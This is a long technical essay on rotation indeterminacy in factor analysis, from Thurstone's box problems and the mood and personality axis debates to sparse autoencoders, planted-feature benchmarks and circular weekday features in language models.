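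The assumption of independence fails for real word vectors. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024), Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured the dependence that remains between the ICA axes. Pairs of axes with strong dependence tended to have related meanings and to share many words. Because even the most independent axes ICA could find were still dependent, the theorems about recovering true factors don't strictly apply.

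A 2025 follow-up, *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, uses the axes to explain why two words are similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This cosine is a sum with one term per axis, so an analyst can list the meanings that contribute most. Once the vectors have been rescaled, rotating the axes changes the terms but not their total, as with the correlation between two mental tests.

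## Thurstone's boxes and other tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true axes of human ability or of a set of word vectors, but researchers can test a rotation method on objects whose factors they already know. In *Multiple-Factor Analysis*, Thurstone did this with boxes, which differ in length, width and height.

### Twenty measurements from three dimensions

Thurstone made up the sizes of 20 boxes and calculated 20 measurements of each from its length x, width y and height z. Nine of the measurements are the square, logarithm and exponential of each dimension. Nine depend on two dimensions, such as 2x + 2y, the perimeter of the base. The other two, the volume and the long diagonal, depend on all three. He then analysed the correlations as if he knew nothing about boxes. Before rotation, none of the three factors matched a dimension. After he rotated them to simple structure, they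 were easy to recognise as length, width and height.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the factor model is linear and a volume is not a weighted sum of length, width and height. But if the boxes don't differ too much, a measurement f changes roughly in proportion to changes in the dimensions:

Δf ≈ aΔx + bΔy + cΔz.

Here a is the rate at which f changes when only length changes, and b and c are the rates for width and height. After rescaling, these rates are the loadings. A measurement that doesn't depend on height has c = 0, so its loading on height is near zero. Each factor in Thurstone's problem has nine such loadings, and oblique axes alone would guarantee only two, so the zeros are evidence about where the axes lie. Thurstone had also made the problem fairly easy, since nine of his measurements depend on only one dimension.

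### The version that defeated automatic rotation

Thurstone's second box problem was harder. According to R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes*, his laboratory measured 30 real boxes, and he drew up 26 functions of their dimensions to illustrate that simple structure stays the same when the measurements change. He published the correlations but not the dimensions of the boxes. He found his solution by rotating three factors by hand on plots, and R Documentation's *Factor Pattern Matrix for Thurstone's 26 box attributes* reproduces it. The usual automatic rules failed when psychologists later tried them on the same data.

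Only three of the 26 measurements (x, y and z) depend on a single dimension. Another 21 depend on two, including areas such as xy, products such as x²y and six ratios such as x/y. To see how this affects varimax in an idealised case, suppose that the three dimensions are uncorrelated, have the same average and the same small spread, and that the measurements contain no errors. Each measurement's loadings then follow from how fast it changes with each dimension. For instance, the area of the base has loadings of 0.71 on length, 0.71 on width and zero on height.

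The true axes can be compared with a false set, also at right angles. The false axes point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, where the numbers are the weights on length, width and height. On these axes, the area of the base has loadings of 0.94, 0.24 and 0.24, so it looks almost like a pure measurement of one factor. Length looks like a mixture, with loadings of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33.

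| | 20 measurements | 26 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on one dimension | 9 | 3 |
| Depend on two dimensions | 9 | 21 |
| Depend on all three | 2 | 2 |
| Varimax criterion on the true axes | 0.375 | 0.253 |
| Varimax criterion on the false axes | 0.242 | 0.287 |

Varimax scores the true axes as simpler in the first problem. In the second, varimax, quartimax and quartimin all score the false axes as simpler, although length, width and height produced both sets of data exactly. These three criteria reward measurements that depend on one factor, and most of the measurements here depend on two. Geomin needs only one zero loading per measurement, and it correctly scores the true axes as simpler. With ε at 0.01, its complexity is about 3.6 on the true axes and 4.5 on the false ones.

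Cureton and Mulaik (1975), in *The Weighted Varimax Rotation and the Promax Rotation*, identified two conditions under which varimax fails, and the boxes meet both. The first is a cluster of measurements midway between two true axes, which pulls the rotated axes towards it. The base's area, perimeter and diagonal form such a cluster between length and width. The second is too many measurements with loadings near zero on the first unrotated factor. For the boxes, that factor is overall size, and the six ratios hardly depend on it.

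Cureton and Mulaik's remedy was to give the measurements unequal weights before applying varimax. A measurement gets the most weight if it has a middling loading on the first unrotated factor, as a pure measurement of one dimension would. Measurements that are nearly the same as the first factor, or nearly unrelated to it, get almost none. In the idealised problem, the weights are 1 for length, width and height, about 0.8 for products like x²y, 0.7 for areas, and nearly zero for the ratios, the volume and the long diagonal. The true axes then score 0.164 and the false ones 0.123. They report that the weighted rotation also solves Thurstone's actual problem, which they call "hitherto intractable".

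This success is less impressive than Thurstone's first one because everyone knew the answer by then. A rule that failed on the boxes would not have been published as their solution. The weights also add an assumption that a psychologist can't check for mental tests, about where pure measurements lie relative to the first factor. In the four-test example, the weights change nothing because all four tests have the same loading on general ability and so get the same weight.

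### Rotating the scores instead

In *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005) solved the box problem by extracting principal components and then rotating the boxes' scores until they were as independent as possible. The rotated scores accurately gave the dimensions of each box. The loadings also turned out to be simple, even though simplicity was not a criterion for the rotation.

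If a dimension takes three evenly spaced values equally often, its kurtosis is only 1.5, so applying varimax to the scores would lead away from the true axes, as with the factors that are present half the time. Jennrich and Trendafilov took their methods from independent component analysis, which can handle light tails. These methods need the individual measurements, so nobody can apply them to the correlations Thurstone published for the 26-measurement problem.

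Their result is stronger evidence for the method than a simple table of loadings would be if the rotation had been chosen to produce one. The rotation used only the distribution of the boxes, so the zeros in the loadings were an independent check, as were the known dimensions. Mental tests have no known dimensions to compare with, but an analyst could still check the loadings for zeros.

### Balls, coffee and Overall's objection

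In 1962 the psychologist Raymond Cattell published two similar tests, one with Dickman on balls and one with Sullivan on cups of coffee. In both, as with the boxes, the factors could be checked against a known physical structure. Cattell's supporters could argue that if factor analysis finds the causes of differences between cups of coffee, it deserves some trust when applied to people.

John Overall objected in 1964, in *Note on the Scientific Status of Factors*, that simple structure need not match physical dimensions. Rectangles can illustrate his point. Suppose their length and width are uncorrelated and have the same average and the same small spread, and an experimenter records each rectangle's perimeter, area, diagonal, ratio of length to width, inverse ratio, and difference between length and width. To a good approximation, the first three measurements depend only on overall size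 and the last three only on shape. Each measurement therefore has one loading of 1 or −1 and one of zero on axes for size and shape, whereas every loading on axes for length and width is 0.71 or −0.71. A perfect method for finding simple structure would return size and shape, even if the experimenter had calculated all six measurements from length and width.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what produced the rectangles. A carpenter who cuts boards sets length and width separately, so those cause the differences between the boards. Someone who enlarges photographs changes their size but not their shape, so size and shape describe those rectangles better. The six measurements have the same simple structure in both cases. Thurstone got the expected answer from his boxes because he had chosen measurements that line up with length, width and height, and a method that could find them. Psychologists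 don't know which mental tests, if any, line up with the causes of ability.

### Tom Swift's metal boxes

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, used boxes to show how badly an analysis can go wrong when the analyst doesn't know the answer. His fictional researcher, Tom Swift, receives 63 solid metal objects and wants a short way to classify them. Armstrong generated the data for seven boxes of each of nine metals. Their dimensions were random whole numbers, with the thickness no greater than the width and the width no greater than the length. Swift took eleven measurements, including volume, weight and surface area, all of which can be calculated from five: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

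Swift used principal components and kept the three that each explained more variance than a single measurement. Together they explained 90.7% of the variance. He rotated them, keeping them at right angles to each other, and named them compactness, intensity and shortness, though he found the first hard to interpret. Shortness was mostly length with its sign reversed. Adding nine more measurements, such as hardness and boiling point, made the results worse. Swift now had five factors, which explained almost 90% of the variance, and he called them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

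Armstrong concluded that an analyst without a prior theory has no way to judge such results. When Swift kept four components from the original eleven measurements, three of them matched thickness, width and length. A reader who knew the theory could prefer this solution for that reason, but Swift didn't know the theory.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Swift had used factor analysis badly, or hadn't really used it at all. They listed six faults:

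- He used principal components, which do not separate shared variance from the variance peculiar to one measurement.
- His rule for the number of components is unreliable.
- He forced the factors to be uncorrelated.
- He reported only loadings above 0.7.
- Cost per pound was the only measurement of its supposed factor.
- Several measurements, such as volume, were not linear functions of the factors.

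The third fault contradicts Armstrong's own design. He required width to be at least as great as thickness, which makes the two correlate. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by his method and found a correlation of 0.60. Thurstone had allowed correlated factors in his own box problem, reasoning that a tall box is likely to be thick and wide too.

Swift's data no longer existed, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation table that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker had generated in the same way. Swift's procedure gave nearly the same three components as before. Preacher and MacCallum then fitted a factor model, chose four factors partly by comparing the table with random data, and applied direct quartimin, an oblique rule. Oblique rules allow factors to correlate, and when they do, loadings can exceed 1.

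| Measurement | Swift's factor | Thickness | Width | Length | Density and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | Compactness | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Width | Compactness | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length | Shortness | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Volume | Compactness | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Density | Intensity | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Cost per pound | Intensity | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

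This describes the boxes much better, but most of the improvement comes from keeping a fourth factor, since Swift's own four components had already separated the three dimensions with orthogonal axes. Oblique rotation removed the remaining overlap. For example, the loading of width on the thickness factor fell from 0.38 to 0.03.

Density and cost per pound still share a factor. Preacher and MacCallum argue that Armstrong should not have expected two factors, because a common factor must affect at least two measurements. The choice of metals probably also contributed. Gold was both the densest and the most expensive of the nine, so density and cost were correlated in these boxes. Rotation cannot show that two properties are distinct if they hardly vary independently in the sample.

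Preacher and MacCallum are right that Armstrong's example doesn't discredit the method, and their way of choosing the number of factors didn't depend on knowing the answer. But Armstrong's warning still holds, because Swift's bad solution explained 90.7% of the variance, and that figure would have given him no reason to keep looking.

### Planted features in sparse autoencoders

A box problem is a single demonstration, so it can't show how often a method works. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969), in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, therefore generated 54 correlation tables from three or seven known factors. In many of them they added a large number of minor factors, because real data never fit the model exactly. The quality of the results varied greatly with the number of main factors, how much variance those factors explained and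 how closely the data followed the model. But nobody could be sure that the simulated tables resembled real ones, which they acknowledged as an "ultimate validity problem".

Researchers now test sparse autoencoders in the same way. They choose a set of directions, called planted features, and generate artificial activations, each the sum of a few of them. Then they train an autoencoder on the activations and check whether its latents point in the planted directions.

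In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active in each. They compared four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average number of active ones. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own as well as together with the rest.

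When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to identify them. Korznikov and colleagues think the other three designs failed because their looser limits on the number of active latents left room for alternative solutions.

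In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions, much as Swift's compactness and shortness factors accounted for most of the variance in the boxes.

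These features were independent, which real ones probably aren't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. Others form a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They trained autoencoders with only 4,096 latents because they expect real language models to also have more features than an autoencoder has latents.

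Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main measure treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matches best. The F1 score combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained most of the information that the latents missed. Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, rebuilt the activations best but was poor at finding the features. When more features overlapped, it explained more variance but matched the features less well.

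When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, Matryoshka came last instead of first. With 20 latents active, the average cosine similarity between a planted feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. A recovery rate depends on how a design was trained as well as on the design itself, so neither ranking can yet be attributed to the designs alone.

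Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that activations are sums of features with fixed directions, and the benchmark's activations are built that way. If a design fails even there, they argue, it is very unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but the benchmark isn't easier than a real network in every respect. They estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If real models represent fewer features than that, a design could do better on them than on the benchmark.

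Success is harder to generalize to real models. A high score would show that a design finds sparse, linear features when they exist and have roughly the planted frequencies and correlations, but not that a language model has such features. Overall's objection applies here too, because the researchers who plant the features also decide that sparse directions are the right answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features may not be linear, and that nobody knows how many to plant or how strongly to correlate them.

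Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage extends to real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared a trained TopK autoencoder with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values, and the restricted versions scored nearly as well on the usual tests. They infer that TopK's success was an artifact of the artificial data, but if random directions can score well on a test, the test may not measure whether TopK has found the right ones.

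Planted data can help with this problem because researchers can use them to check the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and added three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the planted features. A useful measure of quality should rank these autoencoders in roughly the same order as their match with the planted features does. Chanin applied this check and two others to the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. Two of these measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one check at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them.

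## Mood and personality: the same plane with different axes

Psychologists who study mood have no known dimensions to check their factors against. Since the 1980s they have largely agreed that two factors explain most of the correlations between people's ratings of mood words, but they have disagreed about where to put the axes.

In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), James Russell described feelings by how pleasant they are and how aroused the person is. A circumplex is a set of variables that lie in order around a circle. Russell had people judge the meanings of 28 mood words in several ways, and analysed 343 people's reports of their current feelings. In both kinds of data, the words fell roughly on a circle.

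David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalysed earlier studies of self-reported mood in *Toward a Consensual Structure of Mood* (1985). They too found two dominant factors, but varimax rotation gave different axes. Positive affect goes from sluggish to enthusiastic, and negative affect goes from calm to distressed. Watson and Tellegen pointed out that rotating these axes by 45° converts them into pleasantness and arousal. This table gives the loadings for an idealised case, with eight words spaced evenly around the circle and no measurement error.

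| Word | Pleasantness | Arousal | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Excited | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Aroused | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distressed | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Miserable | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Depressed | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 | 0 |
| Sleepy | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Relaxed | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | −1 |

Correlations here are cosines of angles, so "pleased" and "miserable" correlate at −1, and "excited" and "distressed" at 0. Whether good and bad feelings are opposites or independent therefore depends largely on which words are used to measure them. In 1988 Watson, Tellegen and Lee Anna Clark published two ten-word scales for positive and negative affect that were almost uncorrelated (between −0.12 and −0.23). Russell's circle also predicts a low correlation, because the scales use words like "enthusiastic" and "jittery"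 instead of "happy" and "sad".

Each side also had evidence from outside the ratings. Positive affect correlates with extraversion and social activity and follows a daily rhythm, while negative affect correlates with neuroticism and stress and has little daily rhythm. On Russell's side, Peter Lang and colleagues reported in 1993 that when people looked at pictures, their facial muscle activity varied with pleasantness and their skin's sweating varied with arousal. Such evidence can favor one pair of axes, which correlations between words can't do, but here it supports both pairs.

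### Why simplicity cannot choose

If a word lies at an angle θ from an axis, its loading is cos θ, and

cos⁴θ = 3/8 + ½ cos 2θ + ⅛ cos 4θ.

When we add this up over eight words spaced 45° apart, the two cosine terms cancel, wherever the axis points. The fourth powers therefore sum to 8 × 3/8 = 3 on each axis. The squared loadings on each axis always sum to 4, so the varimax criterion is 2 × (3/8 − 1/4) = 0.25 at every angle. With real ratings, the rotation a varimax program returns therefore depends on sampling error and on small departures from even spacing.

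A rule with a sharp corner at zero, such as the sum of the absolute loadings, does a little better. The sum is 9.66 when the axes pass through words and 10.45 when they run midway between them. But Russell's axes and Watson and Tellegen's both pass through words, so both pairs score 9.66. Any rule that treats the words alike gives the two pairs the same score, because a 45° turn only changes which word has which loadings.

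The choice of words can break the tie. Suppose a questionnaire has a second word at each end of the positive and negative affect axes, making twelve in all. The fourth powers of the loadings then sum to 5 on each of those axes and to 4 on pleasantness and on arousal, so varimax gives Watson and Tellegen's solution. Doubling the other four words instead would give Russell's. Varimax therefore repeatedly found positive and negative affect partly because of the words that mood questionnaires included.

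### Testing for a circle

Louis Guttman, who introduced the term circumplex in 1954, described the pattern of correlations that identifies one. Each word in the table has correlations of 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1 with its successive neighbors, and then the correlations rise again. In 1992 Michael Browne turned this pattern into a statistical model in which the correlation between two variables is a smooth function of the angle between them. An analyst can estimate the angles and test how well the model fits.

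Simple structure gives a different picture, with words bunched at the axes and few in between. G. Scott Acton and William Revelle compared ten criteria for telling the two apart in 2004. Several of them are easy to see in an example. Take eight words again, but put two at each end of two perpendicular axes:

- The gaps between neighboring words are now 0° and 90° in turn, whereas on the circle they are all 45°.
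- Turning the axes by 45° lowers the sum of fourth powers on each axis from 4 to 2. On the circle it stays at 3.
- The words' arrows all have the same length in both cases. Equal lengths are necessary for a circle but don't distinguish it from this simple structure.

Real data match neither pattern exactly, so analysts compare their results with simulated examples of each. The outcome also depends on which words the researcher includes. A researcher who adds words to fill every gap is likely to find a circle, while one who keeps only the purest markers of two factors is likely to find simple structure.

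### The exchanges of 1999

Watson, Tellegen and two colleagues reviewed the evidence in 1999 and concluded that mood falls somewhere between simple structure and a true circumplex. They renamed their axes positive activation and negative activation, which made it clearer that neither was simply pleasantness. They still preferred these axes, but now because they thought the axes reflected two biological systems, one for approach and one for withdrawal.

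In the same year, Russell and James Carroll argued that researchers had misread weak correlations between pleasant and unpleasant feelings as evidence of independence. Suppose that happiness and sadness are the two halves of one normally distributed scale, and that people rate each from "not at all" upwards. Everyone on the happy side rates their sadness "not at all", however happy they are. The two ratings then correlate at only −0.47, although the feelings are perfect opposites. Random errors in the ratings bring the correlation even closer to zero.

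Tellegen, Watson and Clark, also in 1999, proposed a hierarchy with happiness versus unhappiness at the top, positive and negative activation below it, and specific emotions at the bottom. The top level resembles Thurstone's second-order factor, since pleasantness is what the lower factors have in common. Michelle Yik, Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett meanwhile fitted four rival descriptions of mood into one plane. By then both sides accepted that pleasantness is a single dimension with opposite ends, but they still disagreed about which axes correspond to causes.

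### Gray's turn of Eysenck's axes

A similar dispute about personality drew on biology from the start. Hans Eysenck described people by extraversion and neuroticism, and attributed introversion to a more easily aroused cortex. In 1970 his former student Jeffrey Gray proposed rotating the axes by 45°. Gray's anxiety axis ran from stable extraverts to neurotic introverts, and his impulsivity axis ran from stable introverts to neurotic extraverts.

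Gray started from the observation that alcohol and barbiturates seemed to make people both less neurotic and less introverted. If such a drug acts on a single brain system, that system's axis must run diagonally across Eysenck's plane. In rats, both the drugs and damage to the septum and hippocampus weakened reactions to signals of punishment but left reactions to signals of reward largely intact. Gray therefore took anxiety to be sensitivity to punishment and impulsivity to be sensitivity to reward. Eysenck expected introverts to learn faster in general, while Gray expected them to learn faster only from punishment, so experiments could test the two theories against each other.

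The evidence does not clearly favour Gray's axes. Gerald Matthews and Kirby Gilliland reviewed both theories in 1999 and found only partial support for either. Gray later moved the anxiety axis closer to neuroticism, about 30° away. In 2000 he and Neil McNaughton revised the theory so that a separate fear system dealt with punishment, while the anxiety system dealt with conflicts between goals. Luke Smillie, Alan Pickering and Chris Jackson argued in 2006 that sensitivity to reward is closer to extraversion than to impulsivity. These changes move both axes back towards Eysenck's.

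The drug argument is also inconclusive, because a drug that acts on two systems at once would move people diagonally even if Eysenck's axes were the true ones. Biology has been cited for both positions, too. If extraversion corresponds to positive affect and neuroticism to negative affect, Gray's diagonals correspond to Russell's axes. Yet Watson and Tellegen appealed to approach and withdrawal systems much like Gray's to support positive and negative affect as the axes. An experiment that acted on one system alone could still decide between the two pairs.

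### Circles in language models

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a neural network than Gray could in a brain, and they have also found circles in neural networks. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise.

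A round Gaussian cloud is reducible by this definition, because its coordinates are independent on any perpendicular axes. A circle is irreducible, because no rotation makes its coordinates independent. For example, a point at the far right must have a height of zero. Neither shape has preferred axes, since all axes work equally well for the cloud and none work for the circle. Rules based on kurtosis can't select axes for the circle either. If the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced around it, the kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction.

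Engels and colleagues looked for candidate irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Real features are irreducible only to a degree, so the researchers scored about 1,000 groups on irreducibility. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

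They then tested whether two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". The intervention had three steps:

1. Fit a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle with the days at equally spaced points.
2. Replace the activation's position on the circle with the point for another day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts.

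In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The experimenters had averaged out everything else, so the plane alone carries most of the information about the day. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The experiment gives strong evidence for the plane but none for any particular pair of axes in it. The choice of which day sits at angle zero doesn't affect the result, because if we rotate the fitted circle and the target point together, step 2 produces exactly the same activation.

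Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds days or months as ordinary numbers rather than by turning the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the month question into "6+8=" made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. At the last word of the prompt, the sum appears around layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

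This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day or month that the model started from, because the circle can store an input without computing the sum. Feucht and colleagues found other circles in the mechanism that computes the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition.

### Is the circle continuous?

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a manifold, here a smooth closed curve, through the average activations for the seven days of the week. Moving a late-layer activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answers smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas moving it in a straight line made the answers jump between non-adjacent days. The curve is therefore a better guide to the model's behavior than a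 single direction from Monday to Thursday.

But an analyst who draws a curve through seven points, one for each day of the week, also decides what lies between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the positions between days are meaningful in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Late in the network, a change in the activation passes almost directly into the output, so a smooth response there is weak evidence of a continuous representation.

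They also looked for inputs that might fall between two days:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbors. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3°, with neighboring days 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.
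- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the days, and not along the arc between them.
- **Ordinary text.** Weekdays in web text looked widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from contexts that shifted all seven days together. After removing that shift, they found seven separate clusters.

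These results suggest that the plane has seven preferred directions, one for each day, so no rotation of two perpendicular axes could line up with all of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because part of the stepwise pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names, and low sensitivity may not mark the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous quantity might behave differently.

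The number of characters in a line of text is closer to continuous. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and describing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't seem to store the count along one direction, even though a linear formula predicts the count from the activations very accurately (R² = 0.985).

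When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional space, the model's predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the space's contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Like the weekday interventions, both of these act on the whole space at once.

One dimension would not be enough for the model to detect the end of a line, which requires comparing the current count with the line's width. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, make this comparison by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest just before the limit. On a single axis, a linear operation can only stretch or shift the count, so it can't produce such a peak. Because the model's own calculation is a kind of rotation, it is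 less natural to expect one fixed set of axes to have a meaning of its own.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Each latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only one direction, so no single latent can represent a plane or a curve. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, each active over a range of counts, with about two active at a time. They regard this division of the curve as in some sense canonical because autoencoders of different sizes produced similar ranges, and they suggest that the start of the line anchors the division. However, some features split further according to line width.

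Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways an autoencoder can capture a curve. It can use a small fixed group of latents that span the curve's space, just as two axes span a plane, or it can tile the curve, with different latents for different stretches. They trained five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, in which many latents overlap and far outnumber the curve's dimensions. Designs with different built-in assumptions divided the space around the weekday circle differently, which suggests that some of the boundaries come from the autoencoder and not the language model. Equally good tilings could also explain some of the differences between training runs.

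Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why the usual sparsity penalty encourages extra latents. Two perpendicular latents can reconstruct every point in a plane, but the penalty is higher for a point midway between them than for one on either axis. A third latent at 45° removes the difference, which lowers the penalty without letting the autoencoder represent anything new. They prove that any extra direction in the plane has this effect if the points are spread evenly around a circle and the penalty is small enough. The proof doesn't cover designs without this penalty, such as TopK. But if a design can use only one latent per point on a circle, halving the largest permitted error roughly doubles the number of latents it needs.

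Their alternative switches latents on and off in groups of six or eight and doesn't penalize individual latents within an active group. In GPT-2, a classifier using one group correctly identified the weekday, month or other member of a category 86% of the time, against 69% for the best ordinary design with the same number of latents. The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and a language model's descriptions of them were less accurate.

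Rotation indeterminacy returns within each group. Rotating a group's values and directions together leaves its reconstruction and the overall size of its values unchanged. The objective that Dalili and Mahdavi analyse depends only on those two quantities, so it is the same for every rotated set of axes within a group. Their training procedure adds some rules for individual latents, which may favor certain axes, but those rules come from the autoencoder and aren't evidence about the language model.

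They tested the groups by intervening in Mistral 7B. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of one from 86% to 41%. For weekdays, the probability fell from 90% to 45%. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these subspaces, but it doesn't favor any particular axes within them, because the removed part is the same whichever axes describe it. They acknowledge that finding a subspace does not automatically give interpretable coordinates inside it. To test one coordinate, an experimenter would have to change it alone and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions within the same subspace.

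## Cattell's proposal: fixing the axes by comparing two conditions

To change one coordinate alone, an experimenter has to know in advance where its axis lies. In 1944 Raymond Cattell proposed a less demanding method, which compares two studies that involve the same factors. If some factors vary more in the second study and others don't, only one position of the axes can explain both sets of results.

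Cattell (1944), in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, described seven principles for choosing a rotation and argued that parallel proportional profiles was the most fundamental. He reasoned that when a real influence gets stronger or weaker, all its loadings rise or fall in the same proportion. There is no reason to expect this of a factor that exists only because of the rotation. Repeating a study on a similar sample would not show which rotation is right. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, quotes Cattell's view that agreement between similar samples is "an empty challenge". The two correlation tables would differ only by sampling error, so infinitely many rotations would fit both.

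### Solving for the axes

Suppose that there are as many measurements as factors, that the factors are uncorrelated in both conditions, and that nothing else contributes to the scores. The loadings Λ then form a square matrix, which we assume has an inverse. Let the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the factors' variances in the two conditions. The covariances of the measurements are

Σ₁ = ΛD₁Λᵀ and Σ₂ = ΛD₂Λᵀ.

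Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first removes Λᵀ:

Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = ΛD₂Λᵀ(Λᵀ)⁻¹D₁⁻¹Λ⁻¹ = Λ(D₂D₁⁻¹)Λ⁻¹.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The columns of Λ are therefore eigenvectors of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a factor's variance in the second condition to its variance in the first. If all the ratios differ, these columns are the only eigenvectors, up to length and sign. If two factors have the same ratio, any mixture of their columns is also an eigenvector, so those two axes remain free to rotate.

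For example, let one factor have loadings of 2 and 1 on two measurements, and the other have loadings of 1 and 2. Both have variance one in the first condition, and the first factor's variance rises to 4 in the second. Writing each matrix row by row,

Σ₁ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], Σ₂ = [[17, 10], [10, 8]] and Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = [[5, −2], [2, 0]].

The last matrix multiplies the column (2, 1) by 4, giving (8, 4), and leaves (1, 2) unchanged. Its eigenvectors are therefore the two columns of loadings, with eigenvalues 4 and 1.

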